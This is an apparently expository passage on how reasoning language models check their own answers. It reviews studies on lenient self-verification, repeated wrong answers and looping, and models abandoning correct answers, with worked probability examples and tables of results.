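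Approval raises the probability that an answer is right only from 70% to about 72%. A rejection is more informative, since only about 32% of rejected answers are right (0.014/0.044), but the check rejects just 4.4% of all answers.

When a model checks its answer again, it still has its earlier reasoning and approvals in its input, and it often repeats the same method. Five approvals in a row may therefore give little more evidence than one. If the checks were independent, each approval would multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and five would raise confidence to about 78%.

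Verifiers' measured error rates vary widely. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a standard set of mathematics problems. Approval from this model would raise confidence in an answer from 70% to about 85%. A specialized model in the same review, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2% of right answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones, so its approval would raise confidence from 70% to about 99%. However, the wrong answers in that test were artificial and may have been easier to spot. Both models are separate verifiers, and error rates may differ when a model checks its own answer inside a trace.

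Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, come closer to the question of self-checking. They gave open-weight models a problem with a proposed answer and asked whether it was correct. Their main measure is the same comparison as in the invented example:

verifier gain = share of right answers among those approved − share of right answers among all

In the example this is about 2 points. In the experiments, the gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and usually largest when the answers came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, perhaps because the few errors a strong model makes are the hardest for it to detect.

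Lu and colleagues suggest that the gain may also be small because reasoning models have already caught the errors they can while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of outputs from DeepSeek's distilled models, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These phrases show that a model often checks its work, but not that the checks find errors.

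*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a related bias on medical questions about images. Six models favored their own answers over those of other models, and this preference was about 7 percentage points stronger when the answer was wrong. A general preference for their own outputs would not explain that difference.

The method of checking also affects the verdict. *SVSR* (2026), a study of models that reason about images and text, compared two methods. When the model solved the problem again, it strongly tended to confirm its original answer. Its verdicts were more balanced when it assumed the answer was wrong and looked for a contradiction, but solving the problem again gave the right verdict more often overall. Many of the original answers were right, which favors a method that tends to confirm them.

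Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found that models' double-checks after an answer consisted mostly of looking over the work for errors. The checks seldom covered what might have caused an error or whether another strategy was needed. The researchers prompted for this fuller kind of reflection in 62 cases where self-correction had failed, and it corrected 43 of them. All 62 answers were wrong, so this doesn't show how often the same prompt would make a model abandon a right answer.

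### What models learn from traces full of checks

Although reflections rarely change an answer, models trained on traces with many reflections do better. To study this, Kang and colleagues collected traces in which the correct answer appears more than six times. They cut each trace at each of its first six candidate answers and had the original model write a reply from each cut. The reply almost always gave the candidate at the cut. This produced six training sets, one for each cut position, of 28 million tokens each. Because longer traces use more tokens, the set cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 questions and the set cut at the sixth covered only 3,405.

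They trained two ordinary language models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on these sets. Cutting the Qwen3-8B traces at the sixth candidate answer instead of the first raised average accuracy by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this and later corrections for only 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem. With traces from R1, corrections accounted for more of the gain, 1.15 of 3.8 points.

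The researchers suggest that extra reflections show the model more ways to solve a problem, which helps it find the right answer the first time, but they did not test this separately. To test whether examples of successful correction would teach a model to correct itself, they used traces for 6,000 problems and varied the share containing a correction from 0% to 100%. The models did not improve at this. After a wrong candidate answer, the chance that the next candidate was right stayed at about 4–6%.

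Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning and found a similar effect. In a 32-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflections grew by only 0.3 points. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.7 and 0.1 points.

### Why training might produce empty approval

Nobody has shown why models learn to approve their answers without changing them, but the reward may partly explain it. In the earlier example with 16 outputs, each of the 12 right ones had an advantage of +0.577 and each of the 4 wrong ones −1.732. Suppose "Let me check. Yes." appears in 9 of the right outputs and 3 of the wrong ones. Its total advantage is 9 × 0.577 − 3 × 1.732 = 0, so training makes the phrase neither more nor less probable. If it appears in 10 of the right outputs and the same 3 wrong ones, the total is +0.58, and the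 phrase becomes slightly more probable although it never changed an answer. This calculation is simplified because it treats the phrase as separate from the rest of the output. It shows that the reward can leave such approval in place, but not that the reward causes it.

Changing answers can also lower accuracy. In the Bayes example, the check rejects right answers in 1.4% of all cases and wrong answers in 3%. Suppose the model replaces every rejected answer, and a third of the replacements for wrong answers are right. It then gains 1 percentage point and loses 1.4, so it would do better to always keep its first answer. An outcome reward could therefore teach a model with a poor check to approve nearly everything. This is conjecture, but it would fit the results of a study of more than a million traces. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found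 that models rarely changed their line of reasoning partway through, that such changes did not become more common with training, and that they seldom improved accuracy.

*When Verification Fails* (2026) offers a different explanation. Most training tasks reward a model for finding some evidence that supports an answer, but a proper check must confirm that every condition holds. In the bookshelf problem, the multiplication supports 4,320, but one unmet condition is enough to rule it out. The paper proposes this as a likely cause but doesn't test it by changing the training.

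If the problem is that nothing rewards an accurate verdict, rewarding one should help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tried this with three small Qwen2.5 models. They had each model solve problems and then judge its own answers, rewarding it only for correct judgments. Half of the answers in each batch were right, so a model that approved everything would be correct only half the time. For comparison, they trained the same models the usual way, rewarding them for solving the problem. The verdicts in the table are on solutions from another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the last two columns are averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

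| Model size | Rewarded for | Correct verdicts | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | solving | 46.0% | 20.2% | 1,604 |
| 1.5 billion | judging | 62.3% | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | solving | 55.2% | 28.5% | 3,273 |
| 3 billion | judging | 65.7% | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | solving | 68.8% | 38.9% | 4,458 |
| 7 billion | judging | 69.5% | 38.4% | 1,152 |

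Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and they used fewer tokens. They also recovered better when GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes at the start of their reasoning. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the 7-billion-parameter model its best result, 40.3%.

The researchers conclude that learning to solve problems does not bring a matching improvement in verification. Their results clearly support this for the two smaller models, but in the 7-billion-parameter model, training on solving raised the share of correct verdicts from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as training on judging did. They tested no larger models, so the advantage of training on judging may shrink or disappear at larger sizes.

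## Why the same wrong answer comes back

A lenient check explains why a model keeps 53 once it has that answer, but not why 53 returns after the model has started over or while it is deriving something else. Researchers have proposed several causes. The model may have guessed 53 from the question before it did any reasoning. The presence of 53 in the trace may make later attempts more likely to reach it. The model may repeat the same misunderstanding in each new derivation. Or it may be in a loop, a stretch of the trace where it repeats the same text or statement without making progress. More than one of these causes can be present in the same trace.

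### An early guess

In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that a model forms a rough guess as soon as it has the question, and that it reflects at length when its reasoning leads to a different answer. They call this guess an internal bias, because the model may never write it down. In one of their examples, R1 counts the letter R in "strawberry". It spells the word, finds an R at positions 3, 8 and 9, and correctly gets three. Then it writes "But I thought strawberry has two Rs" and counts again. The wrong answer keeps coming back, although the correct spelling never gives two, and R1 reaches the correct answer more than ten times before submitting it.

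To measure the guess, the researchers used forced answering at the very start, with no reasoning at all. They did this 64 times per question with differently worded instructions, because the guess can vary. For numerical answers, they then computed how far the guesses were from the answer the model gave after reasoning:

deviation = (1/64) Σ | *g_k* − *a* |

Here *g_k* is the *k*-th guess and *a* is the answer after reasoning. Suppose 40 of the 64 guesses in the counting problem are 53, the other 24 are 47, and the model ends with 47. The deviation is then 40 × 6/64 = 3.75. For multiple-choice questions, the deviation is the share of guesses that differ from the final choice.

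The guesses were mostly wrong. On the 2024 AIME, R1's most common guess was right for one of the 30 problems, and the most common guesses of QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B were right for none. The researchers split the questions in each of three problem sets into a low-deviation half and a high-deviation half. Traces in the high-deviation half were 21% to 43% longer than those in the low-deviation half.

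Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer traces. However, on letter counting and logic questions, the models used about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer regardless of the deviation, so the extra length came afterward. The AIME results are harder to interpret because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and an answer such as 900 will be far from most guesses whether or not the guess has any influence.

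Dang and colleagues then tried to reduce the influence of the guess in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. As soon as the model reached its first answer, they deleted the question from its input and let it continue. This shortened the output after the first answer by 31% to 53%. On the 2024 AIME, the average output fell from 10,796 to 7,706 tokens, and the model solved 20 of the 30 problems instead of 19. On the 2025 AIME, it solved 14 instead of 11, mostly because it no longer got stuck repeating itself.

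However, deleting the question also prevents the model from rereading the conditions, which alone might shorten its checking. The reduced difference between the high-deviation and low-deviation halves is more telling. On the 2024 AIME, high-deviation traces were 43% longer before the deletion and only 12.5% longer after it.

The most direct test changed the guess itself by training the model on false statements of the answers to 500 letter-counting questions with low deviation, using 50 wordings for each question. Its outputs were 28% longer than those of a model trained on false statements about other questions (455 tokens against 355), and its accuracy was lower (83.4% against 89.5%). When the model was trained on true statements for 500 questions with high deviation, its outputs were 31% shorter than the comparison model's, and its accuracy was higher (76.6% against 67.0%). This is good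 evidence that a stored belief about the answer affects how long the model reflects, at least for one 14-billion-parameter model and one simple task.

The researchers suggest that the guess becomes active again whenever the model refers back to the question. In the letter-counting traces, attention to the question was more than four times as high at words that open a reflection, such as "wait", as at other words. Attention is how a network weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. It would also be high if the model were simply checking the question's conditions, so this result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

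Most of these results concern doubt about an answer reached by reasoning, often a correct one. They also suggest how a wrong answer could go uncorrected. Models reflected less when the guess matched the result, so a faulty derivation that arrives at the guessed 53 might get little further checking. Dang and colleagues did not test this case separately.

### Errors already in the text

Once 53 is in the trace, it is part of the input for everything that follows. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how a failed attempt in the input affects the next one. They gave eleven models problems with one or two wrong solutions each and told them to verify each solution before writing a new one. For comparison, the models also attempted the problems without the wrong solutions.

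The problems came from eight sets covering mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. The drafts were failed attempts by the three open-weight models that did best on each set. The researchers kept only problems that these three models solved sometimes but not always, so the drafts contained mistakes that capable models really make. The table gives accuracy on the 13 problems they kept from the 2025 AIME, with 16 attempts per problem.

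| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 20.2% | 11.1% |

With a wrong draft, the open-weight models lost a lot of accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, lost much less, and on another competition GPT-5 scored slightly higher with one wrong draft than without (77.7% against 76.6%). A six-point drop on 13 problems is only 12 of 208 attempts, so the effect on the strongest models in the study is small and uncertain.

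A long wrong draft might lower accuracy just by distracting the model, so lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the new attempts resemble the old ones. Cheng and colleagues measured the resemblance on the Game of 24, where every solution is an arithmetic expression that can be drawn as a tree, with numbers at the ends of the branches and operations joining them. The distance between two trees is the fewest changes needed to turn one into the other, where each change relabels, adds or removes one node.

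For example, with the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 9, one failed attempt is (9 + 3) × (4 − 1) = 36. A second failure, (9 + 3) × (4 ÷ 1) = 48, is one change away, with a division sign in place of the minus sign. The correct solution, 9 × 3 − 4 + 1 = 24, is four changes away. Across the models, attempts made after seeing a wrong draft were significantly closer to that draft than attempts made without it, because the models had kept part of the failed solution's structure.

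Accuracy still fell substantially on every problem set except one that mainly tests knowledge, even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong and warned against copying its answer. On the Game of 24, the new attempts also stayed closer to the draft.

The researchers then looked only at responses in which the model had itself judged the draft to be wrong. In these cases, the two Nemotron models came close to their accuracy without a draft and sometimes exceeded it. On the 2024 AIME problems, however, gpt-oss-20b scored only 28.5%, compared with 17.5% over all its attempts with a wrong draft and 51.9% with no draft. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a model probably recognizes bad drafts more often on problems it finds easy, but that should have raised gpt-oss-20b's score rather than lowered it.

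Several remedies helped. In one, the model first wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, then used it to keep only the draft's correct and useful steps. This raised gpt-oss-20b's score on graduate-level science questions from 16.9% to 43.7%, close to the 47.0% it scored without a draft. Having the model rewrite the draft instead gave 33.3%. On one mathematics competition, rewriting did better than filtering, scoring 62.2% compared with 45.8%. Both methods at least double the computation needed for an answer.

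Cheng and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b to start over after finding an error. Its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the 2025 problems. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

These drafts were finished solutions by other models, placed in the prompt. A model's own half-finished attempt in the middle of a trace may have a different effect, and Cheng and colleagues leave that question open. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they cut failed branches out of wrong traces, which suggests that the effect is similar.

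### The same mistake in every derivation

A model can also discard its earlier work, derive the answer again and still get the same wrong result. Here are three ways to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5:

1. Divide 100 by 3 and by 5 and round down. This gives 33 and 20, for a total of 53.
2. List the multiples of 3 up to 99 and the multiples of 5 up to 100. The lists have 33 and 20 entries, for a total of 53.
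3. A third of all integers are multiples of 3 and a fifth are multiples of 5. Then 1/3 + 1/5 = 8/15, and 8/15 of 100 is 53.3, which is close to 53.

All three checks count the six shared multiples twice, so their agreement doesn't confirm the answer. A useful check must be able to reveal a wrong answer, as the earlier test on the integers from 1 to 15 does, where the same method gives 5 + 3 = 8 instead of the correct seven.

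As with repeated approvals, how strongly agreement supports an answer depends on whether the derivations can fail separately. Suppose a model overlooks the overlap 30% of the time, which gives 53, and otherwise gets the correct answer, 47. If three derivations were independent, all three would give 47 with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and 53 with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. An answer they agreed on would be right 0.343/0.370, or 93%, of the time. If the first derivation determined the other two, they would always agree but would be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single derivation. If half of all traces had independent derivations and in the other half the first determined the rest, an agreed answer would be right 76% of the time.

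*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a trace with this pattern. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model distilled from QwQ-32B, had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It correctly worked out that the last digit must be even and that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, and so must the four in even positions.

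It then set aside the last digit, *E*, which is in an even position. The other three digits in even positions should now add up to 18 − *E*, but the model still required 18. This gave 18 + 18 = 36 − *E*, so *E* would have to be 0, which is not one of the digits. The model noted the contradiction and went back to the rule for divisibility by 11, which it had applied correctly. It then made the same mistake with *E* and reached the same contradiction, and this happened five more times.

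The researchers cut the trace at the first contradiction and had QwQ-32B continue from there. QwQ corrected the equation at once in all five continuations where it always chose the most probable next token. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model with some randomness. All 50 of QwQ's got past the contradiction with valid reasoning, compared with 19 of the small model's. Both models had the same mistaken text in their input, so the text alone did not cause the repeated mistake. Something in the small model made the error likely whenever it reached that step.

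Li and colleagues found that, on logic and planning puzzles, Qwen3-8B sometimes rejected a viable approach after a faulty check and rarely returned to it. Traces with such a rejection were less likely than others to end in a wrong answer, so these rejections do not seem to explain why wrong answers persist. They mainly wasted tokens, affecting 37.5% of the trace.

Some errors depend on the wording of the question. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of answers to puzzles about what is in front of or behind what. GPT-5 gave the same answer 93.7% of the time when the prompt was repeated exactly, but only 85.7% of the time when it was reworded without changing its meaning. Five other models showed gaps of 6 to 11 points. These figures count agreement on both right and wrong answers, but they still suggest that rewording a question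 tests an answer better than repeating it.

Traces can agree on a wrong step even when the final answer is right. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) merges several traces into one graph of shared steps. In a medical example, the merged reasoning correctly concluded that a baby had gastroschisis, but one step named a different defect of the abdominal wall. That step looked reliable because six traces shared it.

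### Loops at low temperature

In a loop, the model no longer produces new derivations at all. How often this happens depends on the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of sampling. At temperature *T*, a token to which the model gives probability *p_i* gets a new probability:

*p_i*′ = *p_i*^(1/*T*) / Σ_*j* *p_j*^(1/*T*)

At temperature 1, the token probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the most probable tokens, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable one.

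Pipis and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. All nine models looped at temperature 0, and looping became less common as the temperature rose. At temperature 0, the Qwen models distilled from R1 looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the model it was distilled from, looped in 4%. Looping was also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

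Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning models were an exception, looping more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." The mathematicians who studied o3-mini-high saw a milder version of this, in which the model kept saying in different words that it was done. Phi-4-reasoning was trained on o3-mini's outputs, which may explain the resemblance.

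If a distilled model had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly, it would not loop more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore suspect errors in what the model has learned. To see how such errors could cause loops, they trained a small network from scratch to find its way through simple graphs:

1. The graph has a start point connected to a junction. Five paths lead away from the junction, and the goal is at the end of one of them.
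2. The network gets a shuffled list of the connections, the start and the goal. It then has to write a walk that ends at the goal.
3. In the walks it learns from, each move goes one step toward the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3.
4. Going back is easy to learn, because it is the same move everywhere. Choosing the right path at the junction is hard, because the network would have to trace each path to its end. It can't tell the five paths apart, so it divides the 0.7 among them and gives each about 0.14.
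5. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable move, which is now the one back to the start, at 0.3. It returns to the junction, where the same thing happens again.

In general, if an easy move has probability *p* and the right move is one of *n* that the network cannot tell apart, the best it can do is give each of the *n* a probability of (1 − *p*)/*n*. If *n* is large enough, the easy move is always the most likely. In a mathematics trace, the easy move might be to restate a known fact, and the right but harder move to find the next idea.

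The results matched this explanation. At temperature 0, the trained network reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, while picking a path at random would succeed 20% of the time. With shorter paths, where the right choice was easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

The formula for temperature shows why randomness helps. With idealized probabilities of 0.3 for going back and 0.14 for each path, the network would go back from the junction 90% of the time at temperature 0.2 and 30% at temperature 1. However, a higher temperature doesn't make the right path any more probable than the four wrong ones. Without examples of exploration, the real network's accuracy rose only to about 20%, the level expected by chance.

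The researchers also trained a network on walks that sometimes tried a wrong path and came back. It reached the goal 72% of the time at temperature 1, but its walks were on average 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 language models mostly stopped looping at higher temperatures, but their responses were still considerably longer than QwQ's.

A second version of the experiment is closer to the repeated 53. Each training walk took one of the five paths at random, followed it to its end and started over if it was the wrong one. This should be easy to learn because each path has a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities deviated slightly from that, and the same path tended to get the highest probability each time the network returned to the junction. At temperature 0, the network therefore kept taking that path, on average 11.8 times per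 walk, and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. At higher temperatures, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

The network's preference must come partly from what it had learned, not just from copying its earlier choice. The path it ranked second also stayed the same between consecutive visits 60% of the time, although at temperature 0 it never took that path and so had no earlier choice of it to copy. When the researchers changed the training walks to favor paths not yet visited, the loops at temperature 0 disappeared and accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests training on traces that take a new option when they return to the same decision, although the researchers have shown the benefit only for these graphs.

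### Numerical loops and statement loops

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, the model repeats a digit or a group of digits for more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, it repeats one or more sentences. To provoke both kinds, they built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems, and instructed the model to write out every step. Some problems require long calculations, such as square roots to hundreds of decimal places, and others require keeping track of many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

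Numerical loops occurred in all kinds of models, but statement loops were mostly limited to reasoning models. At a temperature of 0.6, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had numerical loops on 17% of the problems and statement loops on 45%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model of the same size, had numerical loops on 19% and statement loops on under 1%. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, looped on about 5% of the problems, and these loops were almost always numerical. These rates are high because the problems were chosen to cause loops. On the 2025 AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on only 2 of 30 problems, and Claude and Gemini looped on none.

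Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and a model's size or whether it was distilled, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. This may be partly because Duan and colleagues used different problems, a higher temperature and a mild penalty on repeated words, and compared models across families. In the family that both studies tested, Duan and colleagues also found less looping in larger models, from 62% of problems at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. In the Qwen3 family, the rate stays near 30% at every size, so size seems to matter in some families and not in others. One distilled 8-billion-parameter model looped only half as often as Qwen3-8B.

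According to Duan and colleagues, a statement loop begins when the model can't solve the problem but doesn't stop. It produces more and more sentences that begin with words like "But" or "Wait". At first these sentences return to the same few ideas in different words, and later the wording repeats exactly too. When the researchers grouped sentences with similar activations, they found that the trace was cycling through the same groups before the text began to repeat.

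They attribute the rest to attention. When computing the next token, the models they studied attended mostly to the beginning of the text and to about the last 128 tokens. Once those recent tokens are all repetitions, they make another repetition more probable, which then becomes part of the recent text. The models' uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero when exact repetition started. Pipis and colleagues saw the same rise in confidence in two loops by OpenThinker3-1.5B. In their graph experiment, they could produce this rise by making one training walk in a thousand an endless loop.

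The attention explanation is based on comparing traces with and without loops. Duan and colleagues did not change the attention to see whether the loops would stop, so the attention pattern may accompany the loops without being their main cause.

Growing confidence makes a loop much harder to leave. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) describes this with the probability *e_k* that the model breaks out at the *k*-th repetition. The probability that it is still in the loop after *K* repetitions is

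(1 − *e*_1) × (1 − *e*_2) × ... × (1 − *e_K*)

If a model has a 5% chance of escaping a loop at each repetition, it is still looping after 20 repetitions in 36% of cases. If the chance starts at 5% and halves with each repetition, it is still looping in 90% of cases. The paper adds a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has already occurred. On five models, this eliminated loops that would have run until the model reached its length limit, and reasoning accuracy was no lower than with an existing penalty. The penalty acts only on repeated text, so a model could still derive 53 again in new words.

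Duan and colleagues tried to predict statement loops before they started. They averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence and used a simple probe to turn the average into a score *x_i*, which is high when the activations resemble those in a loop. They then added up the scores:

*S_i* = max(0, *S*_(*i*−1) + *x_i* − *r*)

The constant *r* is a typical score for normal reasoning, so *S_i* grows only when a score is above *r*. With *r* = 0.1 and scores of 0.3, −0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the sums are 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2. The method raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences, so one odd sentence doesn't trigger it.

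Across eight models, the method caught 64% to 76% of loops, on average 36 to 51 sentences before exact repetition began. It also gave false alarms in 24% to 34% of traces without a loop, which would be a problem on ordinary mathematics, where loops are rare. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it caught 74% of loops and gave false alarms in 24% of traces without one. If these rates held on the 2025 AIME, where the model looped in about 7% of cases, only about 18% of the alarms would be for real loops.

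Literal loops account for only a small part of failed reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) sorted futile reasoning into three patterns. Plausible derivations with hidden errors made up 57% to 68% of cases at each level of difficulty, and endless new attempts made up 30% to 40%. The third pattern, exact repetition, fell from 13% on the easiest level to 2% on the hardest. This is consistent with the finding that hard problems cause more loops, because these figures are shares of the failures, and harder problems produce more failures of every kind.

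Returning to a failed starting point is more common than exact repetition. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) looked for traces that repeatedly resumed from a point the model had already found to be wrong. Among failed attempts at the 2025 AIME, this happened in 48% of traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 38% by the 7-billion-parameter version. When the models always chose the most probable token, the figures were 83% and 52%.

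### Telling the causes apart

If a trace on the counting problem contains 53 five times, the first step is to examine the derivations around each occurrence. If they suggest an explanation, the methods for cutting and continuing traces can be used to test it.

| Possible cause | What the trace would look like | What a test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Early guess | The derivations give 47, but 53 keeps returning as a doubt | Answers forced before any reasoning are mostly 53 |
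| Earlier text | New attempts reuse parts of the first failed one | Fewer continuations reach 53 once the failed attempt is gone |
| Shared misconception | Derivations differ but all count the overlap twice | Fresh traces also reach 53, and a hint about the overlap corrects them |
| Loop | The same sentences recur almost word for word | The next token is nearly certain, and a penalty on repetition ends the loop |

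No single test is decisive. A model that tends to overlook the overlap will probably also guess 53 before it reasons, so the forced answers would look the same whether the cause was an early guess or a misconception. The derivations distinguish the two, because with a misconception the reasoning itself produces 53. Removing the first attempt can also mislead if that attempt contained useful work, so a fair comparison would replace it with a correct attempt of similar length.

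Loops are hard to identify because it is difficult to decide what counts as repetition. Under the labeling rules in *Right On Q* (2026), a loop must repeat the same unit of text about eight times in a row, or for about 1,000 characters, with only trivial changes such as a different number. A derivation that the model redoes several times in different words is therefore not a loop, even if redoing it achieves little.

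The cause of repetition can also change within a trace. OpenThinker3-1.5B's first repetition depended mainly on which model was writing, but its second depended much more on the text that the model had to continue. After getting past its contradiction about the last digit, the model looked for sets of three digits that add up to 17. It found all three sets and then repeated the line "7 + 6 + 4 = 17, 7 + 5 + 5 = no" without end. Pipis and colleagues again had QwQ-32B continue the trace, this time from the second loop. At temperature 0, QwQ got stuck in the same loop in all five continuations, although it had escaped every time from the earlier point. With some randomness, 34 of its 50 continuations made progress, compared with 10 of the small model's.

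## Changing the answer: when reconsideration helps and when it loses a correct result

Reconsidering can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the counting problem, for example, a model that already has 47 may replace it with 41, making 47 an abandoned correct answer. Estimates of how often this happens range from about 3% to 33% of attempts, partly because researchers look for the right answer in different ways.

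### How models abandon a right answer

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, compared the answers a model gives after different amounts of reasoning. They tested two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters, s1-32B and a distilled version of R1 (R1-32B), with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. If the model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going. When the budget ran out, they forced an answer. They call a change from right to wrong between one budget and the next a negative flip, and a change from wrong to right a positive flip.

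On the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The researchers report that negative flips (right to wrong) outnumber positive ones (wrong to right) from about 7,000 tokens on, but their counts don't match their accuracy figures. They list 43 positive and 61 negative flips between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, a net loss of 18 problems out of 60, which would lower accuracy by 30 points. Accuracy actually rose by 1.1 points over that range, so the counts don't reliably measure how often R1-32B lost a right answer.

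The researchers also read 80 randomly chosen negative flips by R1-32B on the AIME problems. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In 16 (20%), it tried a different valid method and made a mistake carrying it out. In the other 10 (12.5%), the text became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason. Because the sample includes only cases where the right answer was lost, these percentages don't show how often reconsidering a right answer leads a model to lose it.

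One of their examples is a combinatorics problem whose correct answer they give as 220. At 4,000 tokens, R1-32B had reached 220 with a standard counting argument. It then double-checked with another approach and wrote, "I think I may have overcounted." It reconsidered the boundary cases, and by 8,000 tokens its answer was 198. The same suspicion of overcounting would have corrected 53 to 47 in the counting problem, but 220 was already correct.

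Adding "Wait" may have caused some of these reconsiderations. To check, the researchers looked at 312 traces that had passed 8,000 tokens without prompting. Beyond 10,000 tokens, these had 1.31 negative flips for every positive one, compared with 1.42 when the researchers forced the model to continue.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4,842 cases in which a model that reasons about images and text would have answered correctly partway through its trace but finished with a wrong answer. They used another model, Qwen3.6-35B, to compare the last point at which the answer would have been correct with the finished trace and classify the error made in between. Calculation errors were not the most common type for any model on any of the six question sets. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, they made up 11% to 21% of the losses,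 while logical errors made up 49% to 71%. Most of the rest came from misreading the image. In one case, a model correctly counted 6 bricks, then claimed that two were missing on the right side and changed its answer to 5.

### How often it happens

To find lost answers, Caldarella and colleagues cut each trace after every line and forced an answer. They added the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer. Their loss rate is

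loss rate = questions with a right answer at some cut but a wrong one at the end / all questions

On the 2025 AIME, this rate was 33.3% for both Qwen3 and InternS1, which were tested on text alone. Qwen3 answered 58.3% of the questions correctly, so these losses account for 80% of its errors. InternS1 answered 38.9% correctly, so they account for about 55% of its errors.

Some of these right answers were probably lucky guesses. Qwen3's traces averaged 372 lines, so a typical trace had hundreds of chances to produce the right answer. If the forced answers were independent and each had a 1% chance of being right by luck, about 98% of traces would contain at least one right answer. Neighboring forced answers are usually similar, so the real effect must be much smaller. Caldarella and colleagues point out that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions. In their tests with images, the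 models lost 11% of the right answers they had reached on those questions and 24% on questions with free answers. That is evidence against pure guessing, although the free-answer questions may have been harder.

Another approach is to look for the right answer in the trace itself. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* for models before and after quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. They used GPT-5 to sort the errors of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. At full precision the model made 72 errors, and in 19 of them it had reached the right answer but did not submit it. With one method that uses 3 bits per parameter, it made 265 errors, including 139 of this kind. These traces may not all have replaced a right answer with a wrong one,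 since some may have gone on without settling on any answer.

Quantization changed the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but" much more than those of mathematical symbols. When Lotfi and colleagues made 50 such words less likely in the 3-bit model, the number of errors in which the model reached the right answer but didn't give it as its final answer fell from 139 to 58, and total errors fell from 265 to 194. This suggests that needless reconsideration caused many of the errors.

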